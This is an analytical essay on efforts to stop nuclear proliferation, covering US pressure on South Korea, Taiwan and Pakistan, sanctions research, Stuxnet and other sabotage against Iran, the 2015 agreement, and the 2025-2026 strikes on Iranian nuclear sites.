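The timing fits the view that American threats worked, but France may have mattered as much. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missile technology and was delaying approval of the sale. In December 1975 the French company told a South Korean nuclear official that Giscard doubted South Korea's peaceful intentions. In *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, Choi and Lee (2024) argue that Park gave up the plant when he realised that France would not deliver it, and that until then he had used the contract to extract as much as he could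 from the United States.

American influence still mattered in this version, since Giscard's wish for American technology was one reason for the delay. But if Choi and Lee are right, supply denial produced much of the effect that other accounts credit to threats. Denial requires suppliers to cooperate, and Habib and Lord acknowledged that the United States had less leverage when South Korea could buy elsewhere. French and South Korean officials were already discussing the sale of two power reactors.

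Hayes and Moon mostly credit American reassurance. In August 1975 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, met Park and they agreed that their forces could defeat a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later, after North Korean soldiers killed two American servicemen at the border, the United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers near North Korea every day. The display impressed Park, but it came seven months after he had cancelled the French plant, so it can help explain only the suspension of Project 890. The CIA also thought the project's poor performance and the lack of an urgent need for a bomb had made Park more willing to suspend it.

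American policy then undercut the reassurance. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and another infantry division from South Korea. The United States had threatened to leave if Park built a bomb, and it was now preparing to leave even though he had stopped. Park's government resumed its missile work that September and looked for ways to keep the nuclear option open. In June 1978, however, the CIA found no sign of work on weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing. In 1982 Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, closed the institutes involved in nuclear weapons and missiles (Han 2020, *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*).

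South Korea abandoned its programme over six years, under two rulers. The programme was weak and had no plutonium, so the United States did not stop a nearly finished bomb. It intervened while South Korea still depended on a foreign company for an essential part. The drawbacks were small compared with those of an air strike: some lost sales, an offended ally and possibly some extra promises. In the earlier test, A was low enough that even a moderate reduction in risk justified acting.

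### Taiwan's two attempts

China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and Taiwan began working towards one later that decade. It bought a research reactor from Canada that was well suited to making plutonium. American officials and the IAEA intervened in the late 1960s, the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Within Taiwan, the physicist Ta-you Wu, who advised Chiang Kai-shek on science, opposed an early weapons plan and helped to stop it.

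In September 1976 Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to build reprocessing facilities. He made the promise after the IAEA discovered that Taiwan had been trying to produce weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). Within a year inspectors had caught Taiwan trying to use spent fuel outside the reactor site, in violation of its safeguards. Taiwan depended heavily on the United States, but Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007) describes it as resisting hard and keeping American officials guessing.

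The Americans therefore stopped relying on promises. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes how they insisted that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return separated plutonium the United States had supplied. They imposed extra inspections and sought permission to ship the reactor's spent fuel to America. They also continued joint research on permitted subjects, which let them watch what Taiwan's scientists were doing.

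Taiwan nevertheless began building a secret plutonium separation plant in the 1980s. The United States learned of it from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a leading engineer in the weapons programme who was also a CIA informant. His reports were so specific that American officials expected Taiwan to identify him, and they got him out of the country in January 1988. Under American pressure, Taiwan stopped building the plant and shut down the reactor, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that March. State Department papers from the following months, listed in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014), concern decommissioning the reactor and sending the United States its heavy water, without which it could not run.

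Taiwan wanted the materials, expertise and facilities to assemble a nuclear device within a few months of deciding to, which would probably have been too fast for China or the United States to intervene. According to a document from the National Security Archive, it had no definite intention of assembling one. Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, cites proliferation experts who consider the programme to have been far advanced. But Taiwan did not yet have the capability it wanted in early 1988, when its separation plant was still under construction.

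Waiting for proof that Taiwan had decided to build a weapon would have failed because of the programme's design. By the time such proof existed, the United States might have had only weeks to respond. Chang gave the Americans evidence about the plant while they could still stop it. They had just as much leverage a year earlier, but could not use it against a plant they did not know about. Chance may also have helped, because Chiang Ching-kuo died the month Chang left, and the Americans made their demands to a new president who had not started the programme.

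The 1976 agreement delayed Taiwan's effort by about a decade at most, and possibly less, depending on when the secret work resumed. Taiwan abandoned the effort only after 1988, when it had lost the reactor as well as the plant.

### Pakistan and the waivers

Congress wrote the threat of sanctions into law in the 1970s. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting full inspections, and the Glenn amendment of 1977 applied a similar penalty to reprocessing. A later provision requires the president to sanction any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that receives or detonates a nuclear explosive device (Grimmett, *Nuclear Sanctions*, 2001). The Pressler amendment of 1985, which applied only to Pakistan, made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive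 device.

Pakistan had also ordered a reprocessing plant from France, and the United States persuaded France to cancel that sale too. But Pakistan, unlike South Korea, had another way to obtain bomb material. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, had brought home centrifuge designs, and Pakistan was buying parts from companies across Europe. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid because of the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

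The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, so it waived the sanctions and resumed large-scale aid in the early 1980s. Pakistan kept enriching uranium. In October 1990, after Soviet forces had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no bomb. The United States suspended arms deliveries, including F-16 fighters, and halted joint exercises, according to Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan*. In 1995 Congress approved a one-time exception that released $368 million of equipment but not the aircraft.

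India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed about two weeks later. The United States imposed new sanctions on Pakistan, which had about $30 billion in foreign debt, but Congress began dismantling them within months. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) describes a 1998 law that let the president waive many of the sanctions for a year, and a 1999 law that removed the time limit. President Clinton first waived sanctions under the 1998 law on 1 December 1998. President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. At the time, debt payments took up 60 per cent of the Pakistani government's revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001).

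Pakistan, often cited as proof that sanctions cannot stop a determined state, is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks. During the 1980s, when Pakistan was still working towards a bomb and receiving large amounts of American aid, the United States chose not to use its leverage. By the time it did, in 1990, Pakistan had crossed the threshold. The later sanctions could only punish Pakistan or persuade it to disarm, and disarming would have meant facing a nuclear-capable India without a bomb of its own.

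Pakistan might have resisted sustained pressure as well. It had lost East Pakistan, home to more than half its people, in the war of 1971, and it had no American promise of protection comparable to South Korea's. But the United States never sustained the pressure. Dependence gives the stronger state leverage only if it is fairly one-sided, and during the Afghan war the United States needed Pakistan almost as much as Pakistan needed American aid. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, compared American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan. He found that governments were most likely to give way when they considered their ties to the United States vital, and that the United States had hardly been "steadfast".

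### Why imposed sanctions look like failures

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that most of the success of American policy has been hidden, because a threat that stops a programme before it starts leaves no programme to sanction. Leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they begin. Those who depend on the United States for trade or security have the most to lose, and they do not start a programme if they believe the threat. The leaders who go ahead are the ones who can best withstand sanctions, so when the United States imposes them they usually fail. The cases available for study are therefore not a fair sample of the states that faced the threat, a problem statisticians call a selection effect.

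Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the argument by analysing countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiling a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and examining South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that, since the late 1970s, sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting them. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain from starting one.

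A hypothetical example shows how studying only imposed sanctions can mislead. Suppose that 20 states are considering a bomb, and that 16 of them depend heavily on the United States. The United States credibly threatens sanctions, and 15 of the dependent states never start. The other dependent state starts in the hope of avoiding detection, and the four states that are not dependent also start. The United States discovers and sanctions all five. The dependent state gives up and the other four continue, so someone who studies only imposed sanctions will find one success in five.

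The policy's true success rate depends on how many of the 15 abstainers would have stayed out even without the threat:

| Would have abstained anyway | Would have started without the threat | Stopped by threat or sanctions | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 10 of 15 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 15 of 15 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

All three rows produce the same visible record of one success and four failures. The selection effect is therefore a good reason to distrust a low success rate, but it doesn't prove that the real rate is high. Someone who cites it must still show that the states that abstained wanted a bomb and that the threat changed their minds. Miller's evidence is that restraint became more common after the threat became credible and was strongest among the states most exposed to it.

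His two case studies fit the argument only partly. South Korea and Taiwan both began their programmes before Congress made sanctions a standing threat, so the threat could not have deterred them from starting. Both stopped once it became serious. But Taiwan started again in the 1980s, when the law was well established and Taiwan was still one of the most dependent states in the world. Its leaders evidently thought they could avoid being caught, or that a programme short of a finished weapon would not bring the full penalty. Deterrence must therefore depend on the chance of detection as well as the size of the loss.

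### Guarantees and other explanations

Miller's measure of dependence covers security as well as trade, which makes one rival explanation hard to exclude. A state that relies on American troops has a lot to lose from sanctions, but it also has less need for a bomb because the United States already protects it. Such a state might hold back because it fears losing that protection or because it is satisfied with it, and either motive would produce the correlation that Miller found.

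The South Korean and Taiwanese cases suggest that American protection mattered in its own right. Park began his programme when American troops were leaving, suspended it after displays of American commitment, and allowed some of the work to resume when Carter announced another withdrawal. Taiwan restarted its programme after the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. In 1975, two members of Kissinger's staff had warned that even if the United States stopped the French sale, "the basic incentives for ROK [South Korean] nuclear weapons development will remain".

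Still, guarantees alone cannot explain why Park gave up the French plant when he did. He still doubted the Americans in January 1976, but their warnings over credit and reactors were recent and specific. Protection probably reduced his desire for a bomb, and the threat of losing reactors, and later the alliance itself, made pursuing one too risky. The same threat is unlikely to work against a state that has no protection to lose.

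The general decline in new programmes may also have other causes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict sales of sensitive technology, at about the same time as sanctions became more credible. Tighter supply should have affected dependent and independent states alike, though, so it explains the overall decline better than it explains why dependent states abstained more often. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reviewers of Miller's later book found his emphasis on sanctions convincing.

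The credibility of the threat depends partly on American domestic politics. In 1975 Sneider could tell the South Koreans that Congress would reject their loans, so the warning was harder to dismiss as a diplomat's bluff. In Pakistan's case, Congress wrote strict laws and then repeatedly made exceptions to them. Miller (2019) recommended that the United States put nonproliferation ahead of its other disputes with a country and lift sanctions promptly once that country makes a deal. A government that expects the penalties to continue whatever it does has little reason to stop its program, and this became a serious problem in negotiations with Iran.

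## Sabotage, sanctions and the 2015 agreement in Iran

Iran's first centrifuge designs came from A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment plant. He supplied incomplete plans and parts in the late 1980s and better ones in the mid-1990s, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran then suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, and resumed in 2006 after the talks failed. Until Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran's opponents tried to stop or limit its nuclear work without openly attacking it.

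American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. But Iran kept expanding its ability to enrich uranium, which would let it make bomb material quickly if it decided to. IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges and measured the enriched uranium, and the agency reported the results about every three months. Claims about how much Iran's progress was delayed are therefore easier to check than similar claims about Iraq or Syria.

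### How Stuxnet damaged centrifuges

A centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a thin rotor at very high speed. The rotor breaks if it spins too fast. Iran's standard machine, the IR-1, broke often even without sabotage, and officials close to the IAEA put the failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year.

In mid-2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that could damage industrial equipment. The control system at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a removable drive that someone had used in an infected computer. It interfered with the devices that controlled the centrifuge motors, speeding the motors up or slowing them down for short periods, weeks apart. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

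Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe two clues that connect Stuxnet's code to Natanz. The normal motor speed in the code almost exactly matched that of the IR-1 centrifuge, and the highest speed was close to the speed at which the IR-1's aluminium rotor would fly apart. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government claimed responsibility at the time.

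The damage estimate comes from inspection reports. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges, its peak until then. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one section of the plant. Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines, or six cascades. At the highest normal failure rate, nearly that many would have failed in a year, but these seem to have failed within a few months.

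The evidence that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge failures at Natanz is strong but circumstantial. Inspectors didn't know which motor controls Natanz used, and badly made parts could also have caused the failures. Albright and colleagues thought bad parts were a less likely cause, because an older section had run fairly well and the newer machines had taken a long time to fail. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that a software attack had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

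### The dispute over the delay

Early estimates of how far Stuxnet had set back Iran's nuclear program were large. Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company, suggested five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an essay in Inquiries Journal.

The production data don't support delays of that length. Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, used IAEA figures to calculate how much uranium Iran was enriching to 3.5 per cent, the level for power reactors:

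| Period | Average production per month |
|---|---|
| November 2008 to January 2009 | 52 kg |
| February to May 2009 | 53 kg |
| June to October 2009 | 57 kg |
| Late November 2009 to January 2010 | 78 kg |
| February to early May 2010 | 81 kg |
| May to early August 2010 | 80 kg |
| August to October 2010 | 91 kg |

The number of operating cascades fell from 30 in May 2009 to 24 that November, and stayed at 23 or 24 for most of 2010. Production rose anyway, because Iran got about 75 per cent more out of each centrifuge. Jones calculated that Iran would have lost only about four months of output even if production had fallen in line with the number of machines. He called the story of a long delay a pleasant self-deception that spared officials from admitting their policy had failed.

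His figures rule out a collapse in production but don't show how much Iran would have produced without the attack. Albright and colleagues thought the rising output had hidden the damage, since the machines were still performing far below the level they were designed for. A rough calculation suggests how much Iran lost. In 2010 about 24 cascades were producing 80 kg a month, or 3.3 kg each. Six more cascades running for a year would have added about 240 kg, which is less than three months' production at the rate Iran reached that autumn. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University also put the setback at under three months.

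That calculation leaves out any centrifuges Iran would have added if it hadn't been replacing broken ones. In February 2011 Albright's group concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium, as Dawn reported. The group also suspected that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s, according to the Iran Times, which would have made the loss of 1,000 more serious. But Iran had installed about 18,000 IR-1s by late 2013, so this limit either didn't exist or didn't last. Albright and Stricker, in *Iran’s Nuclear Program in 2011*, judged that Iran had largely recovered from the attack, though they thought Stuxnet might also have delayed more advanced centrifuges.

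In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. In her account, the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities, and the belief that Iran had suffered a major setback let it continue with less attention from abroad. She acknowledged that production might have grown faster without the attack. Her evidence against a long delay is good, but the claim of a net benefit is harder to support. Iran might have improved its security anyway, and the harshest sanctions came after Stuxnet, so its work still drew attention from abroad.

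Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) concluded that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. "At best", he wrote in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. The need for secrecy limited the damage it could do. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a debate with Kello about the importance of cyberattacks, Lindsay pointed out that the attackers had reduced the plant's efficiency instead of trying to wreck it, probably because they feared discovery. A saboteur who wants to continue has to keep the damage small enough that the engineers blame their own machines. Once Iran found the code, it could protect itself and stop looking for faults that weren't there.

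Slayton estimated that the attackers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, according to a summary of her work published by ISSF. She uses this to argue that cyberattacks on machinery don't favour the attacker. But she also estimated that each side valued the Iranian programme at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth up to $2.5 billion, so Stuxnet could have been worth the money even if it achieved little. David Sanger of The New York Times reported that it was also meant to persuade Israel that it need not bomb Iran yet. If it helped postpone an Israeli attack, Iran's production figures would not reflect that benefit.

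### The killing of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four scientists and engineers with links to the nuclear programme and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. The last of the four, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, worked at Natanz and was killed by a bomb that a passing motorcyclist attached to his car. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Tobey (2020) warned that press accounts of the killings were unclear and in some cases probably wrong, which makes it hard to tell how important each man's work was.

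Most experts at the time doubted that the killings would slow enrichment. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA inspector, told Nature (2012) that "the immediate effect is very small". The Diplomat's *Are Iran Assassinations Working?* (2012) concluded that they were not. By then Iran had large teams running machines whose basic design it had possessed for years, so other engineers could replace those killed. Abbasi recovered and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2011. Responsible Statecraft (2020) pointed to two well-funded Iranian universities, linked to the military and nuclear establishment, that could train replacements, and argued that the killings' most lasting effect was to alienate ordinary Iranians.

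Output could keep growing even if the killings did some damage. They may have frightened away recruits or forced scientists to spend time on their own protection, and neither effect would be easy to find in the IAEA's figures. Losing a few people could also matter more in designing a weapon than in running centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* argues that a secret weapons project may confine its most sensitive knowledge to a few people, and that such knowledge can be lost. The paper covers the much larger number of scientists Israel killed in June 2025, and it contrasts those killings with the earlier ones. There is no good evidence that the killings from 2010 to 2012 caused a delay.

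### Oil, banks and a growing fleet

The Security Council had restricted nuclear supplies to Iran since 2006, but the most damaging measures came later. In June 2010 the Council tightened its sanctions, and Congress then threatened foreign companies that sold Iran petrol or handled certain Iranian payments. Under a US law of December 2011, foreign banks that processed oil payments through Iran's central bank could lose access to the American financial system unless their governments significantly reduced purchases of Iranian oil. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iran's main banks.

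Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to just over one million in 2013. Its economy shrank by roughly 7 per cent in 2012 and its currency lost more than half its value. Bad economic management contributed to both, but the loss of oil income was too large and sudden to be a minor cause.

Iran's centrifuge programme expanded throughout the sabotage and sanctions. Iran had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009. Four years later it had about 19,000 at Natanz and Fordow, including around 1,000 of the more productive IR-2m model. Its stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Import controls may have slowed work on the newer machines, which need materials that Iran struggled to buy. Financial sanctions left the government with less money, but it could protect a favoured programme by cutting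 other spending. These sanctions could therefore limit enrichment only if Iran's leaders agreed to limit it in return for relief.

### What Iran agreed to limit

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and stopped expanding its centrifuge fleet in exchange for modest sanctions relief. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015 and took effect in January 2016. It limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. For 15 years Iran could not enrich above 3.67 per cent, enrich uranium at Fordow or keep more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges use. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete,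 which closed its plutonium route to a bomb.

The American government estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Enrichment effort comes in separative work units, and the time needed is roughly

time = units of work required ÷ (number of centrifuges × units each does in a year)

By the standard formulas, producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 4,800 units of separative work from natural uranium, but only about 1,200 from a large stock at 3.5 per cent, because most of the enrichment is already done. Jones had put the IR-1's output at 0.87 units a year. Before the interim deal, about 10,000 working machines and a full stockpile would have produced that amount in around seven weeks, plus time to rearrange the cascades. With 5,060 machines and natural uranium, it would take 13 months. Using the small stock that Iran could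 keep would shorten that by a month or two. Removing the uranium therefore added more time than removing the machines.

A longer breakout time was useful only if inspectors would notice a breakout attempt early. They monitored Natanz and Fordow closely, watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and tracked uranium from the mines onwards. To cheat undetected, Iran would have needed a secret supply of uranium, secret centrifuges and a secret plant. If inspectors asked to visit a suspicious site, Iran could delay them for up to 24 days before the other parties could insist. Critics fairly objected that Iran could remove evidence of small-scale weapons research in that time, though traces of enriched uranium are much harder to remove.

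Critics also disliked that Iran regained its oil market and tens of billions of dollars in frozen funds, some of which it could spend on missiles and armed groups abroad. The limits would also expire. After ten years Iran could begin to install better centrifuges, and after 15 it could build up its stock of enriched uranium again, so its breakout time would shrink even if it kept every promise. The agreement was meant to postpone the problem, in the hope that Iran would want a bomb less when the limits ended.

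### Whether pressure produced the agreement

The timing supports the case for sanctions. Iran lost more than half its oil exports in 2012, elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 after he campaigned on ending its isolation, and signed the interim deal five months later. Under the 2015 agreement, it gave up most of its enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran probably would not have accepted those terms if the sanctions had not hurt.

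The other explanation is that the United States changed its position first. For years it had demanded that Iran stop all enrichment. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in 2012 and again in March 2013, before Rouhani's election. At the March meeting, the Americans indicated that they might accept limited enrichment inside Iran. Iran had also proposed limits in 2005, when it offered European negotiators a first phase of about 3,000 centrifuges. On this view, Iran's growing number of centrifuges gave it the bargaining power to win the right to enrich, and after a decade of pressure it kept more of them than it had proposed for that first phase.

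The comparison with 2005 makes Iran's offer look better than it was, because that offer foresaw later growth to industrial scale and the inspections in 2015 were much stricter. The two explanations are also more compatible than their supporters usually admit. The sanctions gave the United States something valuable to trade, and its concession on enrichment made a trade possible. Secret talks under Ahmadinejad show that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was willing to explore a deal before the election, but the oil sanctions were already in force by then, so the talks don't show that he would have done so without the sanctions.

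Events after 2018 suggest that pressure alone was not enough. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. He objected to the expiry dates and to Iran's missiles and regional allies, and his administration demanded an end to all enrichment. The renewed sanctions at times reduced Iran's oil exports to a few hundred thousand barrels a day, well below the 2013 level, but Iran signed no new agreement. The withdrawal had also taught Iran that a president could cancel the relief it had bargained for, so the episode is not a clean test of pressure alone. But that lesson is also a reason to doubt that even harsher sanctions would have worked.

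### From withdrawal to 60 per cent

Iran kept to the agreement's limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, while European governments tried and failed to restore its trade. It exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and then broke the others in steps, which let it stop if the United States returned.

Sabotage resumed as the agreement broke down. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. That November attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading figure in Iran's earlier weapons work. Days later the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20 per cent and restricting inspections. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges, and within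 a week Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

These two steps are the clearest signs that the campaign backfired. The sequence doesn't prove that sabotage caused either one, since members of parliament had been working on the law before Fakhrizadeh died. A stock of 60 per cent uranium also gave Iran something to bargain with in the talks on reviving the agreement, which had opened in Vienna that April. At the least, the attacks gave the Iranian leaders who wanted to enrich further a strong and timely argument, and did not stop them from doing so.

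Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs very little further work to reach weapons grade. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said that only countries making nuclear weapons enriched to that level, Energy Bulletin reported. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) reported that by September 2021 Iran had assigned a second cascade of advanced centrifuges to producing it, and was learning to go from below 5 per cent to nearly 60 in a single cascade. In the summer of 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. By mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of 60 per cent uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

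Inspectors also knew less than before about how many centrifuges Iran had made. Iran had removed the cameras from its centrifuge workshops, and the IAEA said it could never restore its continuous record of production (Institute for Science and International Security, 2025). That uncertainty made a small hidden plant harder to rule out.

### The time each measure bought

| Measure | Time gained | Main costs | How it ended |
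|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | At most about three months of output, and some delay to expansion | Hundreds of millions of dollars; better Iranian security | Iran largely recovered in 2011 |
| Killings, 2010–2012 | None visible in output | Four deaths; anger in Iran | Iran replaced the men |
| Sanctions, 2010–2013 | None visible in output | Hardship in Iran; lost trade | Iran accepted limits in return for relief |
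| Agreements of 2013 and 2015 | Five and a half years of limits; breakout time of about a year under the 2015 terms | Sanctions relief; acceptance of enrichment | The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |

The months in the second column measure different things. Iran lost some production to Stuxnet, whereas a longer breakout time gives outsiders more warning but does not itself postpone a bomb. The rows also depend on one another, since the agreement might not have happened without the sanctions, and Israel might have bombed Iran before 2013 without the sabotage. Even so, the negotiated limits held the programme back far longer than any covert action did, and they were the only measure that reduced Iran's stockpile.

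The 2015 limits were also reversible, and so were the American commitments. Iran could rebuild its stock of enriched uranium within a few years once it stopped complying, and by the time the agreement collapsed it had learned to build and run advanced centrifuges. If Iran had gone back to the limits in early 2025, before Israel started bombing, its breakout time might not have returned to a year, because a few hundred advanced centrifuges in a hidden plant could have enriched as much uranium as thousands of IR-1s.

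## The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war that was still unresolved in early December. The Osirak and al-Kibar reactors had never operated when Israel destroyed them, whereas Iran had been enriching uranium for most of two decades and could have made bomb material within weeks. The strikes on Iran are therefore the best recent evidence of what force can do to a developer very near the threshold.

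### Iran's position before the strikes

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA figure in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could finish a bomb in three to six months, according to a Reuters article in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. Enriching the uranium further would have taken only a week or two of that time, and the rest would have gone into weaponisation, which means designing, making and testing the parts that turn the uranium into a working bomb.

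Governments disagreed about whether Iran had started that work. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* recounts that American officials maintained Iran had not resumed it since 2003, but that their annual threat assessment had dropped its usual sentence saying so. By February 2025, American and Israeli intelligence had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists exploring a faster and cruder route to a bomb. Israel believed that Iran had secretly kept key parts of its old weapons programme. None of this showed that Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon.

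On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning and they never went.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked nuclear and military sites until 24 June. It also killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, nine in the first strikes, according to an Israeli ambassador quoted in CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. Unlike the killings of 2010 to 2012, these coincided with the destruction of the scientists' workplaces.

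The United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June 2025. Six aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs (about 13.6 tonnes each) on Fordow, according to an American official cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 22, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025). President Trump announced that the sites were "completely and totally obliterated". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the damage was extreme but that he did not yet have a full assessment.

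The strikes severely damaged the enrichment plants. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2025) judged that about 15,000 working centrifuges had probably been lost at Natanz. It was less sure about Fordow because there was no conclusive public evidence of what had happened inside the mountain. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 disabled centrifuges across Iran's sites and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

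The enriched uranium was harder to destroy. Iran kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and the United States bombed the tunnel entrances to block access. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* suggests that the Americans may have thought a direct hit too risky, because scattering that much highly enriched uranium carried a small chance of setting off a nuclear reaction. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, told Reuters that the uranium is probably buried too deep for American bombs to reach.

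### Rebuilding, and the war of 2026

Over the following months, Iran's work to fortify its remaining sites was more visible than its repairs to the ruined ones. Delrue (2026) reported in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* that by February 2026 Iran had buried the three tunnel entrances at Isfahan and strengthened two entrances to Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz. Iran had announced in 2020 that it was building a centrifuge factory at the mountain, and construction continued after the June strikes.

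The attacks on Taleghan 2, a building at Iran's Parchin military site, show how one attack can lead to another. Iran had used the site for nuclear weapons work before 2003. Israel destroyed the building in October 2024, after signs that Iran was again doing explosives research there. Iran then rebuilt it, and *Concrete Sarcophagus at Taleghan 2 Nears Completion* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Iran had almost finished covering the new building with concrete. In March 2026, 17 months after the first attack, aircraft bombed it again. Three large, precise holes in the roof suggested the same heavy bombs used on Fordow, though *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators* (The War Zone, 2026) left this open. The second attack apparently required a much bigger bomb than the first.

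It is still unclear what Iran wanted the building for. In *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso identified a cylinder about 36 metres long that might have been a chamber for testing explosives. They found no unequivocal evidence of a nuclear purpose. Such chambers are important for developing nuclear weapons but are also useful for developing conventional ones.

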